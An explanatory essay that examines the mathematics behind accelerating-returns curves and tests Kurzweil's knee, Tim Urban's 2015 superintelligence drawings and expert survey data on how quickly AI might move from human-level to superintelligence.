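# Accelerating-returns curves in popular accounts of the path to superintelligence

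## How to read a growth curve, and why an exponential has no knee

Accelerating-returns curves are graphs of technological progress that stay nearly flat for most of their length and then rise steeply. Popular accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) often use one to illustrate progress through three stages: narrow AI, which is good at one task, such as playing chess or reading heart tracings; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches humans across the board; and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Tim Urban's 2015 drawings of the road to superintelligence popularized the picture, but most versions derive from the work of the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next.

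The three stages have no dates of their own. The curve adds the timing, including a near-vertical rise from about human-level to far-superhuman ability within roughly a year or less. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that before the middle of this century growth rates would be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical". Whether any real curve supports such a rise depends on what it plots and which kind of growth the measurements follow. Four kinds matter here, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

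### Four kinds of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. If $A$ is the quantity, $A_0$ its starting value and $k$ its growth rate, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA, \qquad A(t) = A_0 e^{kt},$$

and the doubling time never changes. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives some everyday cases in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A bank balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows by about 60% a year. In ordinary speech "exponential" means "very fast", but the savings account is exactly as exponential as the computer.

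In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity stays finite at every date. One formula for it is $A(t) = A_0^{e^{kt}}$, with $A_0$ greater than 1. For example, a number that starts at 2 and is squared every ten years goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Kurzweil maintains that technology often grows this way, so his law in its full form is a stronger claim than plain exponential growth.

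Hyperbolic growth is more violent still. Its doubling times shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date $t^*$. It comes from an equation in which the growth responds more than proportionally to the level, $dA/dt = kA^r$ with $r$ greater than 1. For $r = 2$ the solution has the form

$$A(t) = \frac{C}{t^* - t}.$$

If $C = 20$ and $t^* = 20$ years, the quantity starts at 1 and doubles after 10 years, then after another 5, then after another 2.5, and so on. These infinitely many doublings take 20 years in total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells a version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling computer speeds and each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and the whole infinite series is over in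 four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The formula has to stop fitting before $t^*$, and the practical question is how large the quantity gets before that happens.

A double exponential is easy to mistake for a hyperbola because its doubling time also shrinks. In the squaring example, the average doubling time falls from 10 years to 5 to 2.5, but each halving takes another full decade. On the hyperbola, the doubling time halves with every doubling, so each halving comes sooner than the last. Rising growth rates alone therefore don't imply that a quantity will become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would eventually overtake every exponential but remain finite at every date.

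An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out looking exponential and then levels off at a ceiling $M$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{M}\right), \qquad A(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}.$$

On a logistic curve, the growth rate is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field. Growth is fastest at the midpoint $t_0$, where the curve reaches half its ceiling.

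In the table below all four curves start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. (The double exponential is the squaring example divided by two, so that it starts level with the others.)

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | no value | 3.6 |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | no value | 5.6 |
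| 50 | 32 | 2.1 billion | no value | 8.6 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows could not tell which column the values came from. Even at year 19 the exponential and the S-curve are less than a tenth apart, though the S-curve approaches 10 and the exponential has no limit.

Logarithmic axes are used partly because numbers like 32 and 2.1 billion don't fit on one ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are all the same length. An exponential becomes a straight line, because taking natural logarithms of its formula gives $\log A = \log A_0 + kt$, whose slope $k$ is the growth rate. A double exponential bends upward, and an S-curve starts straight and then levels off. A hyperbola still goes vertical at $t^*$, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without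 bound.

Readers may be tempted to extend a straight line on a logarithmic axis into the future. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) argued that this is legitimate only if time is on a linear axis, the measured quantity is on a logarithmic one, and the forecaster can show that new technologies will continue the trend. He was replying to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, partly to defend his own chart of milestones from the first cells to the computer, on which both axes are logarithmic.

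### The knee

Kurzweil calls the apparent bend in an exponential curve the "knee of the curve". In *The Six Epochs* he defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive, and a drawing in the chapter labels it. He judged in 2005 that technology was just beginning to reach this stage.

On an exponential there is no such place. The proof takes one line:

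$$e^{k(t+s)} = e^{ks} \cdot e^{kt}.$$

Moving a fixed number of years along an exponential curve multiplies every value by the same constant, which amounts to relabelling the vertical axis. Every ten-year stretch is therefore a copy of every other, in different units. The point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees doesn't define a knee, because its position depends on how many centimetres the graph allots to a year.

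An exponential still appears to bend on a linear axis because the axis is scaled to fit the final value. The curve is at half that value one doubling before the end, a quarter two doublings before, and a tenth 3.3 doublings before (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32). The last 3.3 doublings therefore take up 90% of the height, and all earlier growth is in the bottom tenth. The curve seems to take off in the last sixth of a chart that covers 20 doublings, and in the last twelfth of one that covers 40. A chart of only three or four doublings shows a gentle curve without a corner.

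A quantity that doubles every two years, plotted from 1960 to 2000, seems to take off in about 1993. If the chart is extended to 2010, the take-off seems to come in about 2003, and the value for 2000, which was the highest point on the old chart, is now at 3% of the height, on the part that looks flat.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, objected to the knee in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book. He drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He concluded that the knee's position depends on when the observer judges the values to be high. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kelly made the same complaint about the end date, because an exponential chart looks nearly vertical at whatever year it stops. He illustrated this with drawings by Philip Winston,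 who repeatedly extended one curve by ten years. With each extension, the part that had looked steep flattened and a new steep part appeared at the right-hand edge.

Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences change as it grows. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, another three doublings took it from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world. Kurzweil had also never relied on growth becoming infinite. His 2001 essay describes the coming "Singularity", his name for a time of change too rapid for unaided humans to follow, as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", and immediately adds that growth rates "remain finite".

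This is a reasonable reply, but it redefines the knee as a level at which something in the world changes, and in each of Kurzweil's own illustrations that level comes from outside the curve. *The Six Epochs* describes a lake where lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The story depends on the lake having a known area. The 2001 essay retells the story of the inventor who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the next, and so on. The amounts become serious in the second half of the board, and Kurzweil remarks that computing, after slightly more than 32 doublings, had just reached that point. But a chessboard has 64 squares, and nobody knows how many times computing will double. For the Arpanet, the evidence that 80 million nodes mattered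 more than 80,000 is what people did with them.

Thresholds of this sort may well exist for AI. An obvious candidate is the point at which AI can do the research that improves AI. When Kelly reposted his essay in 2026, a reader made a similar point, that in a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, the rules change abruptly while the temperature changes smoothly, and that no argument about axes rules this out. Kelly agreed and wrote that such a transition could come any day. But evidence for one has to come from studying what systems can do at a given level and what follows from that, because the drawn curve would have a bend with or without a threshold.

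Reaching a threshold does not by itself speed up growth. On an exponential, growing by a given factor takes the same time wherever the growth starts, before or after the supposed knee. If ability doubled every year, and far-superhuman meant a thousand times human, going from human to far-superhuman would take about ten years. For this to take one year, ability would have to double about every five weeks. A double exponential would eventually reach that rate, because its doubling time shrinks, but its growth rate is itself an exponential and has no knee either. To predict when the doubling time would reach five weeks, someone would have to measure how fast it is falling.

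### The ceiling that early data cannot show

Modis defined the knee differently, in a way that does identify a specific point. He holds that nothing grows exponentially forever and that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. The knee could then be the point where the S-curve visibly diverges from the exponential it first followed. When the S-curve has reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a proportion $p/(1-p)$. That is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 15% at 13% of it, and 100% at the midpoint. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis reckoned that most readers would call a 15% gap significant, which puts the knee at 13% of the ceiling, with about sevenfold growth still to come.

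Modis looked for the same proportion in history. Cumulative oil production in the United States had reached about 7% of its eventual ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses. World population was at 8% of its ceiling when, according to some historians, the population explosion began. Modis argued that if technology has reached its knee, it can grow by only about one more factor of ten, which is far too little for Kurzweil's Singularity.

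Modis's argument is weaker than its arithmetic. Kurzweil's knee is the moment when people notice a trend, so Modis has to explain why they would notice it at about a tenth of its ceiling. He offers a rule of thumb: a process that has achieved less than 10% of its growth cannot have a serious impact on society, much as a seedling less than a tenth of its full height can still be eaten by rabbits. The historical cases don't establish the figure either. In his 2006 review, the same three examples (oil, population and the number of transistors on a chip) had given figures from 3% to 28% with somewhat different dates and ceilings.

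In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil said he had made the point about S-curves himself. A single technology such as the vacuum tube follows one, but then the transistor takes over, then the integrated circuit, and the price of computation keeps falling exponentially across all of them. He estimated from the physics of computation that trillions-fold improvements were still to come. Modis had already argued in the chapter that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The two agree that growth has a ceiling and looks exponential until fairly near it, but they disagree about how high the ceiling is.

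Early data cannot settle where an S-curve will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). In the logistic equation, the ceiling $M$ appears only in the factor $1 - A/M$. While $A$ is far below $M$, that factor is almost exactly 1, so early measurements pin down the growth rate but carry almost no information about $M$, and a little noise obscures even that. Real processes also need not slow down as gradually as the logistic formula assumes. The paper constructs a family of S-curves that are perfectly exponential up to half their ceiling. For these curves, even infinitely many error-free measurements below the halfway mark could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

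S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the turning point too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the real turning point arrived, the fitted one stayed close to the current date. Estimates of the ceiling likewise drift towards about twice the present level, so before the turning point, they suggest, it is usually safer to read such an estimate as a lower bound. Their examples include a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. Little more than a year later, the count was at least ten times that. Modis made a similar forecast when 18% of people outside the United States and the European Union used the Internet. He expected the share to level off at 33% within ten years, though not to stay there forever. It is now well over half.

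In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and argued that growth was close to levelling off. FAI's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same day. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the forecast first among misidentified S-curves, ahead of official forecasts that had solar power levelling off year after year while it kept growing. He doesn't dispute that exponentials end, but objects that forecasters tend to put the end at the moment they are looking.

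Alexander suggests that anyone with no model of the underlying process should assume a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI from 2019, he gets a median estimate of seven more years and a 22% chance that it ends within two. The arithmetic is correct given the assumption, but he admits that the starting date is somewhat arbitrary, and a different date would change both estimates. The method spreads probability over possible end dates when the process is unknown, and it contains no information about AI.

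Even when growth has accelerated, the data may not show which curve it follows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures had clearly sped up. But several accelerating curves predicted the data well on each of those three, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Two such curves can both fit the few years on record, yet one can project steady gains over the next few years and the other a near-vertical rise.

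### What the vertical axis measures

The name for the shape of any curve of AI ability depends on the chart's scale. One of the four measures in the Epoch AI comparison was task length, and the group took its logarithm before fitting any curves. An exponential fitted to those logarithms is a double exponential when task length is measured in hours and minutes.

The shape of a growth curve depends on how ability is scored. Suppose the best AI system in the world gets better every year, in any pattern. If we score each level of ability by the date at which some system first reached it, the best system's score rises by one point a year, and the graph is a straight line. If we instead score each level as 1 divided by the number of years between that date and some future year $T$, the graph is a hyperbola that rises without limit as $T$ approaches. Neither scoring method changes how the systems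 rank or when they appeared.

Scores that people actually use behave in the same way as those two, and chess programs are the standard example. On the Elo scale, the usual chess rating, a lead of 100 points means that the stronger side can expect to score 64%. In a follow-up on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s and found a nearly straight line over more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He inferred that exponential inputs had produced only linear progress. Ord objects to readings of this kind because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong has odds of two to one. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in odds, and it is hard to see why either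 should be the true measure of chess skill.

Even a vertical asymptote can come from the choice of measure. A machine that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, at 99.9% once in 1,000, and at 100% never, so the average run between failures becomes infinite. A plot of that run rises without limit, while a plot of the same machine's success rate climbs the last few percentage points and stops at 100%. Ord compares this with a problem in the early mathematics of black holes, where an apparent infinity at the edge turned out to be an artefact of the coordinates. He also shows that an asymptote survives a change of scale whenever growth without bound on one measure implies growth without bound on the other. Taking logarithms therefore preserves it, but converting to a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, removes it. The difference between exponential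 and faster-than-exponential growth is easier to lose, since taking logarithms can erase it.

Naming a unit doesn't remove these choices, but it lets readers see which one was made and ask whether a thousandfold gain in that unit would mean a thousandfold gain in anything else. The unit could be calculations per second, people, or hours of a programmer's work. The drawing in *The Six Epochs* on which Kurzweil marked the knee has a vertical axis labeled "Technology Capability" and numbered from 0 to 160, with no unit. With a different scale, he could have drawn the same progress as a straight line.

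## Tim Urban's 2015 drawings of the road to superintelligence

Tim Urban, who writes and illustrates the blog Wait But Why, published two long articles about AI in early 2015. They start from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and argue largely through hand-drawn graphs. According to *the ai revolution link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first article had 22,000 shares on social media on the day the second came out. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, published that May, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that the two articles were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligence safe, corrected some of Urban's claims but agreed with him in general.

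### What the drawings plot

Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), the first of two articles, opens with a drawing of a figure standing on a line that has been almost flat and is about to turn straight up. The next drawing leaves out everything to the figure's right, because people can't see the future, and the figure's position now looks ordinary. The horizontal axis shows time, with only a vague scale, and the vertical axis shows human progress, with no units. A reader complained about this in the comments on Boing Boing's *"The Road to Superintelligence," meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*.

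Urban does offer a unit of his own, the Die Progress Unit, which is enough progress to kill a time traveller with shock. He imagines fetching a man from 1750 to 2015, where the cars, the phones and the recorded music might literally finish him off. If that man wanted to play the same trick on somebody else, a visitor from 1500 wouldn't do, because 1750 would surprise him without killing him. The man would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities. The hunter-gatherer he fetched would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years, to find someone who had never met fire or language. Successive units therefore took over 100,000 years, about 12,000 years and about 250 years. (Urban has also told the story on stage with George Washington as the traveller, as Knowledge at Wharton reports.)

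The dates are real enough, but the deaths are Urban's guesses, and three intervals are too few to establish a trend. The 12,000-year interval is about an eighth as long as the one before it, and the 250-year interval is about a fiftieth as long as the 12,000-year one. If every later unit took an eighth as long as its predecessor, infinitely many would fit between 2015 and the early 2050s. If each took a fiftieth as long, they would all have ended by about 2020. Few people would dispute one of the story's comparisons, that daily life changed more between 1750 and 2015 than between 1500 and 1750. A longer list of events would not necessarily be better evidence, because someone has to choose the events. Kurzweil's chart of milestones has the same problem.

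The first article ends with a drawing of a line that reaches human-level intelligence and then shoots up. Its vertical axis shows the intelligence of a machine, whereas the opening drawing's showed the progress of humanity as a whole. Urban has no formula for converting one into the other, so the steepness of the first curve isn't evidence that the second will be steep.

In the second article, Wait But Why arranges minds on a staircase, with ants and chimps below humans and empty steps above. A machine two steps above us would surpass us by as much as we surpass chimps, and one near the top would be to us as we are to ants. The staircase has no time axis, but according to the text, a machine might need years to climb one step from the chimp's level, only hours per step once it is two steps above us, and might climb four steps every second once it is ten steps above us.

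If "hours" means one hour, the time per step has to shrink by a factor of about 3.3 each time to reach a quarter of a second in eight steps. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the machine would climb infinitely many steps in under an hour and a half. This is hyperbolic growth, so the staircase goes well beyond the law that Urban started from.

The second article also borrows a graph from a December 2014 TED talk by Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning expert. The graph shows a gently rising line for human performance, an exponential one for computers, and a mark for the present. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, Howard says that deep learning "grows in capability exponentially" and that in five years computers "will be off this chart". He doesn't name a unit or give any measurements for the graph, so it is hard to say what would have counted as leaving the chart by 2019. Just before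 presenting it, he had demonstrated how one person working with a computer could sort 1.5 million pictures of cars by camera angle in 15 minutes, with 97% accuracy. Howard compared this with work that used to take five or six people about seven years. The demonstration showed a large gain on one task, but a growth curve would require a series of such gains.

These drawings are illustrations rather than plots of data. The first article also uses Kurzweil's chart of computing power per $1,000, which plots real machines but shows only hardware prices. The only other solid data in the two articles are survey results, which don't show a near-vertical rise.

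### A historical trend and a feedback loop

Urban argues that AGI is probably nearer than it feels, because progress has sped up over thousands of years and people in the middle of it can't see the steep part of the curve ahead. He then describes what an AGI would do. Jason Kottke (2015) picked out the central passage when he recommended the articles in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. In it, an AI as clever as a village idiot works on its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's level. It then finds the work easier and makes bigger leaps, which make still bigger leaps possible.

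In one scenario in the first article, quoted by Muehlhauser, the machine takes only another 90 minutes to become "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". If it was at human level when those 90 minutes began, its intelligence doubled about every five minutes. Even a near-vertical rise requires a doubling only about every five weeks.

The early arrival of AGI and the fast climb after it are separate claims that need separate support. The historical trend bears on when AGI will arrive. The climb depends on a feedback loop in which the machine does the research that improves the machine, and no such loop was running in 1750 or 12,000 BC. Kurzweil's law also includes feedback, since each stage supplies better tools for the next, but throughout the history Urban describes, the people using those tools had much the same brains as their ancestors. The record can show how strongly progress fed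 on itself under those conditions, but not how strongly it would do so once the researchers themselves could double in number or speed. Whether progress has been accelerating or slowing therefore doesn't settle whether the loop would be explosive or fizzle out.

Muehlhauser questioned Urban's claim that most models of how to reach AGI involve AI improving itself, asking, "Says who?" He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, and AI to do most or all of it afterwards by improving itself.

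Muehlhauser also pointed out that people disagree about the historical trend. Urban had written that more changed between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985. Muehlhauser allowed that this may be true of information technology but thought it might be false of most other areas, such as energy and transport. He listed Tyler Cowen, Peter Thiel, Robert Gordon and others who hold that innovation in general has slowed, along with several critics who dispute their arguments. He thought most of what Urban wrote doesn't depend much on who is right. That is true of the fast climb, which depends only on the feedback loop, but less clear for the opening drawing, which shows human progress in general.

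Urban gives a fair account of an objection to this loop. Sceptics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Gary Marcus think the Kurzweil camp vastly underestimates the problem. In Urban's summary, they might argue that each further step in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel out the exponential growth in the means of achieving it.

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, describes asking Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each additional level of the brain-like hierarchy takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so that "we can expect to add levels linearly". On that account, a machine would climb at a steady pace even while the effort behind it grew exponentially, which is far from the four steps a second in Urban's staircase. Kurzweil was explaining why he still expected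 human-level AI by 2029, and his levels are not Urban's steps, so the letter doesn't refute the staircase. It does show that someone can fully accept the law of accelerating returns without drawing a near-vertical rise in machine intelligence.

In 2017, Kelly concluded that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially; he could find no evidence that its output was. Epoch AI found a later speed-up in capabilities, so a flat denial is now out of date.

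### What the surveyed experts expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the survey that Urban used. Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to suppose that such a machine existed and estimate how likely it was that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. Urban treats these two levels as AGI and superintelligence, which is close enough. The median answers follow.

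| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |

A near-vertical rise would have to happen within about a year, and the median respondent gave only a 10% chance of the rise happening within about two years. The chance of it happening within hours could only be lower. Urban had written that many thinkers in the field expect a very quick transition. Muehlhauser agreed, but noted that this was a minority position and referred readers to the same survey question.

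Urban reported the 10% and the 75% accurately and then estimated that the median expert would have given a 50% chance to a transition of about 20 years. This was reasonable, since a straight line between the two medians crosses 50% at 19 years. Half the respondents expected AGI by 2040, so he added 20 years and got 2060 for superintelligence. Adding medians is only a rough method, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. If Urban had drawn his own estimate on a graph from 2015 to 2060, the climb from AGI to superintelligence would have been a gradual slope filling 20 of the 45 years.

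Urban's date of 2060 depends heavily on one group of respondents. People at the two conferences on artificial general intelligence, a minority who want to pursue general AI directly, supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave by far the highest probability of superintelligence within thirty years of AGI. Muehlhauser recommended using the answers of the most-cited authors instead. They put even odds on AGI by 2050 and on superintelligence within thirty years of that, which by Urban's method moves the date to 2080. However, only 29 of the 100 people in this group replied, which is a small base for any forecast.

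Later surveys got much the same answer about speed. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), AI researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI would vastly outperform humans at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares that survey with repeats in 2022 and 2023. The two-year median was 10% in all three surveys, and the thirty-year median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 2023.

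Over the same period, the expected arrival date changed a lot. In the published version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the median year for high-level machine intelligence fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, 14 months later. Researchers thus expected it 13 years sooner but didn't change their minds about the climb afterwards, as one would expect if they saw the two as separate questions. They didn't reject the feedback loop either, since the median respondent in all three surveys gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

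These surveys record opinions, the latest from 2023. Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years from when they are made. Urban summarized their own median as "25 years from now". The surveys can't rule out a fast climb, but they show that the cliff in Urban's drawings was not the expert consensus in 2015 and had not become the consensus by 2023.

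Muehlhauser gave a physical reason to doubt the 90-minute version. Much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process to finish. Even if each experiment took one second, only 5,400 could be run in a row in 90 minutes. Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism". He argues that living cells take days or months to give results, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone still has to check them against reality.

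This limits some fields more than others. A superintelligence could run many experiments at once and choose them better, but it couldn't speed up a drug trial much. AI research takes place largely on computers, so it is limited by computing time rather than by how fast cells divide. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a machine could master all of science in an afternoon, but weaker against the claim that one could quickly get better at designing AI.

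### One scale for every mind

The staircase and the line that shoots past human level both place every mind on one scale. The best-known argument about distances on that scale comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains it. Measured by neurons or by the evolutionary work required, the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimp, though people tend to imagine that the two are about equal. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimp might therefore go from ordinary person to Einstein in a day.

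Alexander had earlier turned the picture into a timetable in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. On his scale, rats score 30 points and chimps 60. Humans run from 90, for the village idiot, to 100, for Einstein, and the average person scores 98. In the timetable, computers match rats in 2020, chimps in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot. The computers gain exactly two points a year throughout this alarming sequence, with no feedback or exponential growth. They cross the human range in five years because Alexander made it ten points wide.

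The record of game-playing programs doesn't fit this spacing. Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing, but he changed his mind about how well the evidence supported it after the researcher Katja Grace collected the data. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until the last stretch, which was quick. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

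A wide human range could explain a slow crossing. Alexander tried a scale with mice at 10, chimps at 20, the village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. On that scale, steady progress takes decades to cross the human range. He also found this uncomfortable, because if evolution added so much intelligence in so short a time, adding more may be easy. He had no independent way to choose between the two scales, which give different forecasts from the same rate of progress.

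Urban holds that we could never comprehend what a machine two steps above us on the staircase can do, just as a chimp can't comprehend that humans built a skyscraper. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that humans have conceptual tools that chimps lack, so the gap between us and such a machine need not resemble the gap between chimps and us. We can already use game theory and evolutionary theory to infer some things about any future intelligence, for example that its parts will probably compete for finite resources.

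Kelly rejects the single scale. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, and that nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* adds that a chimp would probably beat an athletic man at choosing a safe route through the treetops. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects engineering trade-offs to stop any one machine from doing everything better than we do, and asks why humans might not already be near the maximum.

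The best reply is that two minds can be compared without a single scale if one is better at nearly everything. A decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any scoring system. Müller and Bostrom doubted that intelligence could be compared along a single dimension, so they asked about professions. They quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Counting the dimensions of intelligence doesn't settle whether such a machine is possible. Computers have already passed the best humans at arithmetic, chess and Go, so humans are not at the maximum in at least some dimensions.

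The reply justifies the word "superintelligence" but not the drawings, because comparing minds domain by domain shows which is ahead without giving a height to plot. Kelly's objection doesn't affect the question in the surveys, though, because measuring the time between two events requires no vertical axis. That question was how many years would separate the first machine that matches typical humans in most professions from the first that far surpasses everyone in most of them.

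AI in 2026 partly supports both sides. Narrow programs fit Kelly's picture well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Newer systems have a much wider range. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* credits large AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but it warns that a language model can appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do. The breadth of these systems counts against Kelly's expectation that machines would remain separate specialists. Their unevenness, which the word "jagged" describes, supports his other point, that a single number would misdescribe them.

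Unevenness also makes it unclear where on Urban's graph the line should turn. A machine whose weakest skill has only just reached human level may have been far beyond us in its strongest skills for years, so it never resembles the village idiot or Einstein. The feedback loop depends mainly on how good the machine is at AI research. If that skill passes human level well before the rest, the climb could begin before anyone would call the machine an AGI. If it is among the last to do so, the machine might match people in most professions for years without speeding up its own improvement much.

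## Kurzweil's chart of computing power per $1,000

The only chart of real machines in Urban's articles came from Kurzweil. It shows a form of price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, at each date since about 1900. Among the original accelerating-returns curves, it is based on the best measurements, because each point represents the speed and price of a particular machine.

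### Forty-nine machines and five technologies

For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculation (used for the 1890 US census, for example), relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upward on his logarithmic axis. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He concluded that the growth was double exponential.

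Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of the five technologies. Kurzweil's strongest claim, which he later repeated to Modis, is that a new technology takes over whenever the S-curve of the old one levels off. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to succeed it.

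A chain of S-curves can explain why growth outlasts any one technology, but not how fast it will be. If a technology makes computing a thousand times cheaper over 20 years before it levels off, price-performance doubles about every two years. If the next technology needs 40 years for the same gain, growth continues but the doubling time rises to four years. For double exponential growth, each new technology must deliver its gains faster than the last, and only measurements can show whether this happens.

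*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, uses a longer series and shows less smooth growth. Nordhaus collected data on 253 computing devices, starting with pencil and paper. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. To reach modern machines, he had to chain together several different performance tests, which could have introduced a large error, so he checked the result directly. A Dell computer doing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications was 470 billion times faster than a person. His index gave 410 billion, which is very close for a chain of tests covering a century and a half.

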